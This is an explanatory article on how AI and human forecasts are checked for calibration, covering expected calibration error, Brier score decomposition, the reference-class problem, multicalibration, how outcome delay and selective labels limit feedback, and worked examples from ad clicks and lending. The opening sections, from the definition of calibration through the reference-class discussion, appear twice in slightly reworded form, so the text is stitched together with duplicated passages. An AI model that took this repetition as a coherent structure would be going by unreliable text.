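# Outcome feedback and the calibration of deployed AI systems

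## What calibration is and why checking it takes outcomes

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. If it rains on about 80% of the days when a weather service forecast an 80% chance of rain, the service is calibrated at that level. Meteorologists checked forecasts this way decades before machine-learning researchers did. The same definition applies to AI systems that estimate the probability that a patient will develop sepsis, that a borrower will default, or that a chatbot's own answer is correct.

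Checking calibration requires outcomes, the recorded facts that show whether predictions came true (machine-learning papers call them labels). A prediction resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone can score it. Deployments differ widely in how many of their predictions ever resolve. A weather service can check tomorrow's rain forecast by tomorrow night, but a court that keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come back if released. Whether to trust an AI system's probabilities depends a good deal on how many of its predictions resolve.

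### Measuring calibration

Take a yes/no prediction. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(X) be the probability the system gives after seeing the information X. The system is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p

A system is calibrated if, among all the cases it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out to happen. For outcomes with more than two possible values, there are dozens of competing definitions. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson tried to list them all and gave up. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) instead sorts the main ones into three families, which coincide for yes/no outcomes under suitable choices. Researchers who study multiple-choice questions usually reduce them to the yes/no case by asking whether the answer the model picked is correct.

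One example can illustrate all the measures. Suppose a system made 200 predictions. It gave 100 of them a probability of 0.8, and 70 came true. It gave the other 100 a probability of 0.2, and 20 came true. The 0.2 predictions matched the observed frequency exactly, but the 0.8 predictions should have been 0.7.

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. The example yields two points, one on the diagonal at (0.2, 0.2) and one below it at (0.8, 0.7). A point below the diagonal means the stated probability was too high, and a point above it means the stated probability was too low. Real systems give hundreds of distinct probabilities, so an analyst has to sort them into bins first. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that the diagram is sensitive to the choice of bins. If 30 of the 0.2 predictions had come true instead of 20, both groups would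 be off by ten percentage points in opposite directions. An analyst who put all 200 predictions in one bin would miss both errors, because the average prediction and the observed frequency would both be 0.5.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |oₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, N is the total number of predictions, pₖ is the average stated probability in the bin, and oₖ is the fraction of the predicted events that happened. In the example, the ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 11 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Across all the question sets, the models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct. In one test, a model guessed the age at which a person would die and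 gave its confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3 guessed about equally well, scoring 53.8% and 53.0%, but Gemini's average confidence was 53.4% and Haiku's was 79.8%. Their ECEs were 0.025 and 0.267.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, and for a prediction of 0.2 these values are reversed. The squared errors in the example add up to 70 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.64 + 20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04 = 38, so the average over the 200 predictions is 38/200 = 0.19.

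That 0.19 mixes several things together. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart. With b for the base rate, the fraction of all cases that happened (here 90 of 200, or 0.45),

B = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

- **Miscalibration** is ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0² = 0.005. It measures how far the stated probabilities sit from the observed frequencies.
- **Discrimination** is ½ × 0.25² + ½ × 0.25² = 0.0625. It measures how well the predictions separate cases that happen from cases that don't, and it lowers the score.
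- **Base-rate uncertainty** is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. It depends on the events alone, and no forecaster can do anything about it.

The terms combine as 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. Meteorologists call the miscalibration term "reliability" and the discrimination term "resolution". The second name can be confusing, because a forecast also "resolves" when its outcome comes in.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when forecasters state the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If forecasters are scored on the gap |p − y|, someone who believes 0.7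 can improve their expected score from 0.42 to 0.30 by exaggerating and claiming certainty.

### Calibrated and nearly useless

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the same 200 cases the base rate, 0.45, without examining any of them. The event happens in 45% of the cases, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't show which cases are more likely than others.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each of Murphy's terms can be calculated as a difference between two Brier scores. Miscalibration is the score of the original predictions minus the score after replacing each probability with its observed frequency (0.19 − 0.185). Discrimination is the base-rate forecaster's score minus that corrected score (0.2475 − 0.185).

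| Predictions for the 200 cases | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2, as issued | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.19 |
| Corrected to 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.185 |
| 0.45 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Perfect foresight (1 or 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0 |

A buyer who ranked systems by ECE would pick the lazy forecaster over the one who can tell a 70% case from a 20% case. That would be a bad purchase, and hard to repair afterwards. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert put it, a statistical correction can in principle always fix miscalibration, and no such correction can add discrimination. (The correction itself needs past outcomes.)

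The reverse failure is common in medicine, where researchers often report only the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. The AUROC is about 0.75 in the worked example, and it would stay the same if every 0.8 became 0.99. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examined the top three entries from a 2020 skin-cancer detection contest, whose winner had an AUROC of 0.949. The models separated melanomas from harmless spots well, but they often overstated the risk, and they had calibration problems on images from a new dataset.

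Calibration lets people act on a stated probability without second-guessing it. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) gives a theorem to this effect. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and someone always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were true, their average payoff falls short of that of the best rule based on those probabilities by at most twice the ECE. An action that costs 0.75 and pays 1 if the event happens looks worthwhile at a stated probability of 0.8, but over the example's 100 such predictions it costs 75 and returns 70. Spread over all 200 predictions, the loss of 5 is 0.025 each, which is within the bound of 0.1.

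The theorem covers only rules that use nothing but the stated probability, so it holds for the lazy forecaster too. A probability must be calibrated to be taken at face value, but calibration alone doesn't make it useful. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with an image classifier that is right half the time. A confidence estimate of 0.5 for every image is calibrated. So is one that gives 0.8 to half the images and 0.2 to the rest, if those are the true accuracies. Only the second estimate lets an operator pass the low-confidence half to a person and keep a set that is 80% correct.

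### Why one outcome settles nothing

If a system gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, we can't tell from that outcome whether the system was wrong, since three in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions fail. One case can refute only a stated 0% or 100%. For anything in between, an auditor needs a fairly large collection of predictions. If a calibrated forecaster makes a hundred predictions at 80%, 70 or fewer will come true about once in ninety tries. With only ten predictions, seven or fewer will come true about a third of the time.

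Deciding which cases to group together is harder than collecting enough of them. Collina and colleagues use the example of Alice, a patient who may develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. No other patient has exactly her history and vital signs, so any probability for Alice comes from grouping her with people who resemble her in some respects, and different groupings give different numbers. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of everyone who attended, 99% failed to pay. Among the former boy scouts there, 10% failed to pay, and among the Canadians a third. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. Each of these figures could be used as the chance that Alfred didn't pay, and the attendance records don't determine which one to use. Hájek, in *The reference class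 problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies.

Roth and Tolbert answer that the problem shrinks when a system makes many predictions. Data can show that a model is wrong about a group, even if they can't show that it is wrong about Alfred. If two models disagree about a large number of people, those people form such a group. Suppose one model gives them 30% on average and the other 60%. Once their outcomes are known, the observed rate will show that at least one model is wrong. I think this is about as much reassurance as is available, and it depends entirely on learning the outcomes.

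## What calibration is and why checking it takes outcomes

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather service forecasts an 80% chance of rain on many days and it rains on about 80% of them, the service is calibrated at that level. Meteorologists checked forecasts this way decades before machine-learning researchers took up the idea. The same definition applies to AI systems that estimate the probability that a patient will develop sepsis, that a borrower will default, or, in a chatbot's case, that its own answer is correct.

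Checking calibration takes outcomes, the recorded facts that show whether predictions came true (machine-learning papers call them labels). A prediction resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone can score it. Deployments differ widely in how many of their predictions resolve. A weather service that forecasts rain for tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained, but a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back for trial. How far anyone can trust an AI system's probabilities depends a good deal on how many of its predictions resolve.

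### Measuring calibration

Take a yes/no prediction. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(X) be the probability the system gives on the information X. The system is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p

Predictions are calibrated if, for each probability p, a fraction p of the cases given that probability happen. For outcomes with more than two possible values, there are dozens of competing definitions. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) say they tried to list them all and gave up. They sort the main ones into three families, which coincide for yes/no outcomes under suitable choices. Researchers who study multiple-choice questions usually reduce them to the yes/no case by asking whether the answer the model picked is correct.

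To illustrate all the measures, suppose a system has made 200 predictions. It gave 100 of them a probability of 0.8, and 70 of those came true. It gave the other 100 a probability of 0.2, and 20 of those came true. The 0.2 predictions matched the observed rate exactly, but the 0.8 predictions were too high by 0.1.

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. The example yields two points, one on the diagonal at (0.2, 0.2) and one below it at (0.8, 0.7). A point below the diagonal means the stated probability was too high, and a point above it means the stated probability was too low. Real systems give hundreds of distinct probabilities, so an analyst has to sort them into bins first, and the diagram is sensitive to the choice of bins, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out. For example, if 30 of the 0.2 predictions had come true instead of 20,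 both groups would be off by ten points in opposite directions. An analyst who put all 200 predictions in one bin would then find an average prediction of 0.5 and an observed frequency of 0.5, and would miss both errors.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |oₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, N the total, pₖ the average stated probability in the bin and oₖ the fraction that happened. In the example, the ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 11 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Across the question sets, the models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave their confidence that the guess was within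 a given number of years. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3 guessed about equally well, scoring 53.8% and 53.0%. But Gemini's average confidence was 53.4% and Haiku's was 79.8%, giving ECEs of 0.025 and 0.267.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The squared error of a 0.8 prediction is 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails. For a 0.2 prediction, these values are reversed. The squared errors in the example add up to 70 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.64 + 20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04 = 38, so the mean over the 200 predictions is 38/200 = 0.19.

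That 0.19 mixes several things together. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart. With b for the base rate, the fraction of all cases that happened (here 90 of 200, or 0.45),

B = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum, ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0² = 0.005, is miscalibration, the distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The sum after the minus sign, ½ × 0.25² + ½ × 0.25² = 0.0625, is discrimination, which measures how well the predictions separate cases that happen from cases that don't. The last term, 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, is uncertainty that comes with the base rate, which no forecaster can change. Together they give 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. Meteorologists call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". The second name can be confusing because a forecast also "resolves" when its outcome comes in.

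The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when forecasters state the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. For the Brier score, if the event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Under the absolute error |p − y|, for example, someone who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.42 for saying so but 0.30 for claiming certainty, so they can get a better expected score by exaggerating.

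### Calibrated and nearly useless

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the same 200 cases the base rate, 0.45. The predicted event happens in 45% of them, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which cases are more likely than others.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes the comparison easier by expressing each of Murphy's terms as a difference between Brier scores. Miscalibration is the score of the original predictions minus the score after replacing each probability with its observed frequency (0.19 − 0.185). Discrimination is the lazy forecaster's score minus that corrected score (0.2475 − 0.185).

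| Predictions for the 200 cases | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2, as issued | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.19 |
| Corrected to 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.185 |
| 0.45 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Perfect foresight (1 or 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0 |

A buyer who ranked systems by ECE would pick the lazy forecaster over the one who can tell a 70% case from a 20% case. That mistake would be hard to repair because, according to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, a statistical correction can in principle always fix miscalibration but can never add discrimination.

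The opposite mistake is to look only at discrimination. Medical researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a random case where the event happened got a higher probability than a random case where it didn't (ties count half). For the worked example it is about 0.75, and it would not change if every 0.8 became 0.99. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examined the top three entries from a 2020 skin-cancer detection contest, whose winner had an AUROC of 0.949. The models separated melanomas from harmless spots well, but they often overstated the risk and had calibration problems on new data.

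Calibration lets people act on a stated probability without second-guessing it. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) gives a theorem to this effect. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, someone who always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were true gets an average payoff at most twice the ECE below that of the best rule based on those probabilities. Suppose an action costs 0.75 and returns 1 if the event happens. It looks worthwhile at a stated probability of 0.8, but over the example's 100 such predictions it costs 75 and returns 70. Averaged over all 200 predictions, the loss of 5 is 0.025 per prediction, well within the bound of 0.1.

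The theorem covers only rules that use nothing except the stated probability, so it holds for the lazy forecaster too. A probability must be calibrated to be taken at face value, but calibration alone doesn't make it useful. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the example of an image classifier that is right half the time. A confidence estimate of 0.5 for every image is calibrated, and so are estimates of 0.8 for half the images and 0.2 for the rest, if those are the true accuracies. Only the 0.8/0.2 estimates let an operator pass the doubtful half to a person and keep a set that is 80% correct.

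### Why one outcome settles nothing

If a system gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, we can't tell whether the system was wrong, because three in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions don't come true. A single outcome can refute only a prediction of 0% or 100%. To check anything in between, an auditor needs a fairly large set of predictions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten predictions at 80%, seven or fewer will come true about a third of the time. If the forecaster makes a hundred, 70 or fewer will come true only about one time in ninety.

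Deciding which cases belong in the collection is harder than getting a large enough sample. Collina and colleagues use the example of Alice, a patient who may develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. No other patient has exactly her history and vital signs, so any probability for Alice comes from grouping her with people who resemble her in some respects, and different groupings give different probabilities. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

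Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell an old puzzle about a rodeo. Among all attendees, 99% didn't pay, compared with 10% of the former boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The records support putting the chance that he didn't pay at 99%, 10% or 33%, and nothing in them determines the correct number. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies doesn't help, since the other standard interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem, as Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too*.

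Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a system makes many predictions. Data can show that a model is wrong about a group, even though they can't show that it is wrong about Alfred. If two models disagree about many people, those people form such a group. If one model gives them an average probability of 30% and the other 60%, the observed rate will contradict at least one of the models once the outcomes are known, though Alfred's own probability will remain as uncertain as before.

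### Right overall, wrong for a subgroup

The 100 predictions of 0.2 in the worked example were exactly calibrated. Suppose that 50 of them were about men and 50 about women, and that 2 of the predictions about men and 18 of those about women came true. The rates are then 4% and 36%, so 0.2 was far too high for the men and far too low for the women. The point for these predictions on the reliability diagram is still exactly on the diagonal, because the overall rate is 20%.

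Real systems make errors of this kind. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor of whether a language model's answers are correct. On computer-security questions where the predictor gave 70–80% confidence, its confidence averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so it appeared well calibrated. They then split the answers by the model's written reasoning. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, but only 50.0% of the answers were right where the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% elsewhere.

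Medical examples tend to be harder to interpret. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* describes a model of in-hospital death after stroke in northern Israel. The model predicted 41 deaths among 487 patients, and 41 occurred. Among Jewish patients it predicted 25.4 deaths and 31 occurred; among Arab patients it predicted 15.6 and 10 occurred. The matching totals are expected, because the researchers had fitted the model to these same patients. The subgroup gaps might be due to chance, because each group's confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths includes 1.

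*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2017) introduced a stronger standard called multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every one of a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for 86% of the more than 120 models on one internal platform. But someone still has to choose the groups, or the features that define them, and an auditor can't check calibration within a group that has too few outcomes.

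### Three jobs for outcomes

A model becomes calibrated mostly through training. The developer fits it by optimising the average of a strictly proper score over past cases. Gneiting and Raftery note that the fitted parameters approach the true ones as cases accumulate. This assumes the model has the right form, which is a big assumption. Of the tasks that use outcomes, training usually needs the most, but the outcomes can be old. A five-year outcome delay (the wait between a prediction and its outcome) does little harm to a developer with twenty years of records, as long as conditions haven't changed.

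Staying calibrated takes fewer outcomes at a time, but they must be recent and keep coming because of drift, a change after deployment in the cases or in how they relate to outcomes. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* documents drift in a tool that predicts the five-year risk of a kidney disease getting worse. Newer drugs have improved patients' prospects, and the tool now overestimates risk for those in its intermediate and higher risk groups. A full check of today's predictions will take five years. A bank can use a calibrated model's probabilities to estimate its average losses without waiting for anyone to default, which is one of the main attractions of calibration. If drift makes the model miscalibrated, those estimates become wrong, and the bank can't detect the error from the probabilities alone.

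Showing others that a system is calibrated can take fewer outcomes than training it did, but they must be outcomes the developer has not already used to fit or correct the model. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that decomposing the score on a single archive of forecasts overstates what recalibration could achieve. In the extreme case, every prediction has a different value, so each "observed frequency" rests on one outcome and the corrected forecasts appear perfect. An outsider also needs to know both how big the gap is and how strong the evidence for it is. Tax and colleagues describe two models that both have a calibration error of 0.05, which is 20 times the scatter expected from chance for one model but only twice for the other, where it could be luck. The outcomes must also come from the cases the claim is about. A hospital that wants to rely on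 a model for patients over 80 needs outcomes for patients over 80, even if the overall figure is good.

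## Six questions that show how much outcome feedback a deployment gets

Someone who runs an AI system, or has to decide whether to believe its probabilities, can learn a good deal about its feedback before calculating a single score. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Does the prediction ever resolve?
2. How soon?
3. Does every case return an outcome, or only some?
4. Does acting on the prediction change the outcome?
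5. Is the recorded outcome the thing the system predicted?
6. Are there enough similar cases?

If a prediction never resolves, nobody can measure its calibration directly. Sometimes the event is impossible to observe, such as the verdict in a lawsuit that the parties settled. Often the prediction is badly worded. "This patient will probably improve" has no date and no test for improvement, so nobody can mark it wrong. A clerk could score a more specific prediction, such as "This patient will leave hospital alive within 14 days."

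The outcome delay limits how recent the evidence can be. If outcomes take a year, the newest complete calibration figures cover predictions made a year ago and miss any drift since then. A team that replaces its model every six months will retire each version before learning the outcome of any of its predictions. It can learn whether its methods tend to produce calibrated models, but it can't check the model it is using now.

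Outcomes that go missing by chance do little harm, since the operator only has to wait longer. Selective labels are a bigger problem. They arise when someone's decision determines which cases return an outcome, as when a hospital tests only the patients a doctor is worried about. Suppose 30% of cases return an outcome and the event happened in 80% of those. With no information about the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, and collecting more outcomes in the same way wouldn't narrow the range.

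Acting on a prediction can make it come true or stop it from coming true. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but a doctor who gives antibiotics because of a sepsis warning may prevent the sepsis, and the warning then goes into the records as a false alarm. An operator whose predictions can affect outcomes in this way has to log how people responded to each prediction as well as what happened afterwards.

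The recorded outcome may also differ from the event the system predicted. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimated the probability that an AI agent had completed its task. Another language model judged whether each run had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of the runs compared. Suppose agents really succeed 80% of the time and the judge is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures. It will record 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% successes, so a perfectly calibrated system will appear overconfident by six points, and collecting more runs will not correct this. The error can be proportionally larger for rare events. If an event happens in 1% of cases and 1% of the records are wrong, the recorded rate is close to 2%.

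### How many outcomes are enough

Whether there are enough similar cases is partly a matter of arithmetic. To estimate an observed rate near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

outcomes. For predictions near 80% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246. If 30% of cases return an outcome, the system has to make 820 predictions near 80% to yield that many. At 20 a week this takes 41 weeks, plus the outcome delay. With a delay of three months, the whole check takes about a year.

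Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of outcomes needed to about 980. Even at the wider margin, 246 outcomes are enough for only one point on the reliability diagram. Predictions near 20% need another 246, and predictions near 50% need 384. Each subgroup also needs its own outcomes. If patients over 80 make up 5% of the cases in this example, collecting 246 of their outcomes takes 820 weeks, or nearly 16 years.

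For events near 1%, a margin of five percentage points is too wide to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,520 outcomes. The auditor then knows only that the rate is roughly 0.5% to 1.5%, and the estimate rests on about 15 events.

The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent, and they often aren't. Patients on the same ward catch the same infections, and users of the same software release run into the same bug. If outcomes come in batches of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many outcomes, or 467 instead of 246. Pooling different kinds of cases reaches the target sooner, but it can hide errors in subgroups.

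### When feedback teaches people

Psychologists asked most of these questions first, about human experts. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, called a learning environment "kind" if people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgments, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. The standard example of a wicked environment is that of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue before diagnosing them, and he was always right, because he was spreading typhoid with his unwashed hands. His predictions resolved, he learned the outcomes promptly, and the diagnoses were accurate, so he could have discovered the problem only by asking whether his own actions changed the outcome.

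*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the idea more exact by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they later predict. In its example, a personnel manager uses a test to select job applicants. The manager never finds out how the low scorers would have performed, because they weren't hired. If the high scorers get excellent mentors, their performance will make the test look better than it is. The pool of applicants may also change without the manager noticing. The paper notes that larger samples might not help when the two sets of cases differ systematically.

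In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had spent his studying skilled firefighters and nurses, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect an infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock pickers lack reliable cues because share prices already reflect useful public information.

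Reliable cues are necessary for discrimination but not for calibration, since a forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated without them. Feedback matters more for calibration. Kahneman and Klein warn that finance professionals and intelligence analysts often get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. The confidence they gain from their short-term judgments then carries over to the long-term ones. An operator should therefore ask the six questions separately about each kind of prediction a system makes.

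The best-known evidence that good feedback works on people comes from the card game bridge, where one player commits to winning a set number of tricks and everyone finds out within minutes whether that happened. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren found that expert players gave well-calibrated probabilities of success, while amateurs were overconfident. Keren's explanation was that bridge hands are related, so the outcome of one helps a player judge the next. Learning the answer to one general-knowledge question, such as the longest river in Europe, doesn't help anyone judge how sure to be about an unrelated one, such as the capital of Brazil.

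*Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022) repeated the study with 190 amateurs in Warsaw, who made 2,318 predictions. Contracts succeeded about 75% of the time when players rated them certain or nearly certain, and about 40% of the time when players rated them impossible or very unlikely. Paying for accuracy made no difference. Amateurs see outcomes just as promptly as experts do, so prompt outcomes alone can't be enough for good calibration. One possible reason is that bridge players rarely put a number on their chances, so they have nothing to compare with the outcome.

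Chess players have public ratings based on their results, yet many believe they are better than their rating. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated tournament players with an average of 18.8 years' experience. On average, they put their true ability 89 points above their rating, which by the rating formula means expecting to score about 63% against an equally rated opponent. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. The top-rated players were calibrated, as Keren's experts were, though neither study can separate the effect of feedback from other causes of expertise.

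The form of the feedback seems to matter. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Their calibration improved in a single step when they were given summaries of it, while being told only the outcomes had very little effect. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people summaries after each of 11 sessions of 200 judgments, and almost all the learning came after the first summary. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

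Even training that reduces overconfidence may not teach people to match their confidence to their accuracy. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course. The analysts were overconfident at first when estimating ranges for unknown quantities, and they improved after the course. They were already underconfident on true/false questions and became more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly taught the analysts to be less confident in general.

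### What carries over to machines

Much of this difficulty applies only to people. A computer can log every probability and compare it with the outcome, without wishful thinking. Bare outcomes helped human forecasters very little, but they are enough for a machine because recalibration software summarises them. An operator with a few hundred good outcomes can therefore expect to gain more from them than the players in a bridge club could.

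A wicked environment is as much a problem for AI systems as for people, since no software can recover outcomes that nobody recorded or undo the effect of a treatment. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building a prediction algorithm overlap heavily with the six questions. The conditions include a reliable, measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and enough stability that the algorithm won't soon become obsolete. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep monitoring the algorithm, but they warn that operators grow less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

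Keren's point about related items matters for AI because outcomes can be expensive. Zhang and colleagues note that each run of an agent costs computing time, tool use and human checking, so they designed a method that could learn from a few hundred runs. It would help a great deal if outcomes from one task could calibrate a system on another. The evidence conflicts:

- *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a companion model to estimate confidence on mathematics problems, and its estimates stayed well calibrated on factual questions.
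- *CALIBER* (2026) also trained on mathematics. Calibration improved on science and trivia questions, although clear errors remained.
- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated confidence from a model's internal activity. The gains carried over between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics.
- Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of tasks and got the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared on GAIA, a set of tool-use problems they had left out of the training.

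Outcomes from a related task are a sensible starting point for a new deployment. But with results this mixed, an operator can't know in advance whether the calibration will carry over, so someone still has to collect outcomes from the new task and check.

### Advertising clicks and loan defaults

Suppose an advertising platform predicts whether a user will click on an ad. The prediction always resolves if the platform records "no click" after a set time, and most clicks come within seconds. The platform gets an outcome for every ad it shows, but none for ads it never shows, perhaps because it predicted few clicks. Acting on the prediction changes the outcome somewhat, because promising ads get better positions on the page, which attract more clicks. The platform can correct for most of this by logging the position and predicting clicks for that position. The record of clicks is fairly accurate,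 apart from accidental and automated ones. It is a much poorer record of sales, which are what advertisers usually want, because sales may come days later or in a shop where the platform can't see them.

A platform that shows a million ads an hour collects 1,520 outcomes in under six seconds, enough to estimate a 1% click rate to within half a percentage point. That is too coarse for setting prices, since an ad with a 1.5% click rate is worth three times as much as one with 0.5%. Cutting the margin to a twentieth of a point takes about 152,000 outcomes, which the platform collects in nine minutes. It has too few outcomes only for narrow groups. For example, a new ad that it has shown 200 times will have about two clicks.

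A lender that predicts defaults does worse on nearly every question. A prediction that a borrower will default within a year takes the full year to resolve if the borrower keeps paying, but a default can show up in month four, so a lender that checks its predictions early gets a distorted default rate. Like Hogarth's personnel manager, the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, and the ones it turns down are mostly those its model rated riskiest. The loan terms also affect the outcome, since a higher interest rate can push a struggling borrower into default and a smaller loan can prevent one. Lenders often record a default when a payment is 90 days overdue, although some of those borrowers catch up later and cost the lender little.

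If 3% of approved borrowers default and the lender wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, it needs about 1,120 loans. At 100 loans a month, that means 11 months of lending and another year of waiting. Those borrowers also all lived through much the same economy. If the economy was good, their outcomes don't show how accurate the lender's probabilities would be in a recession.

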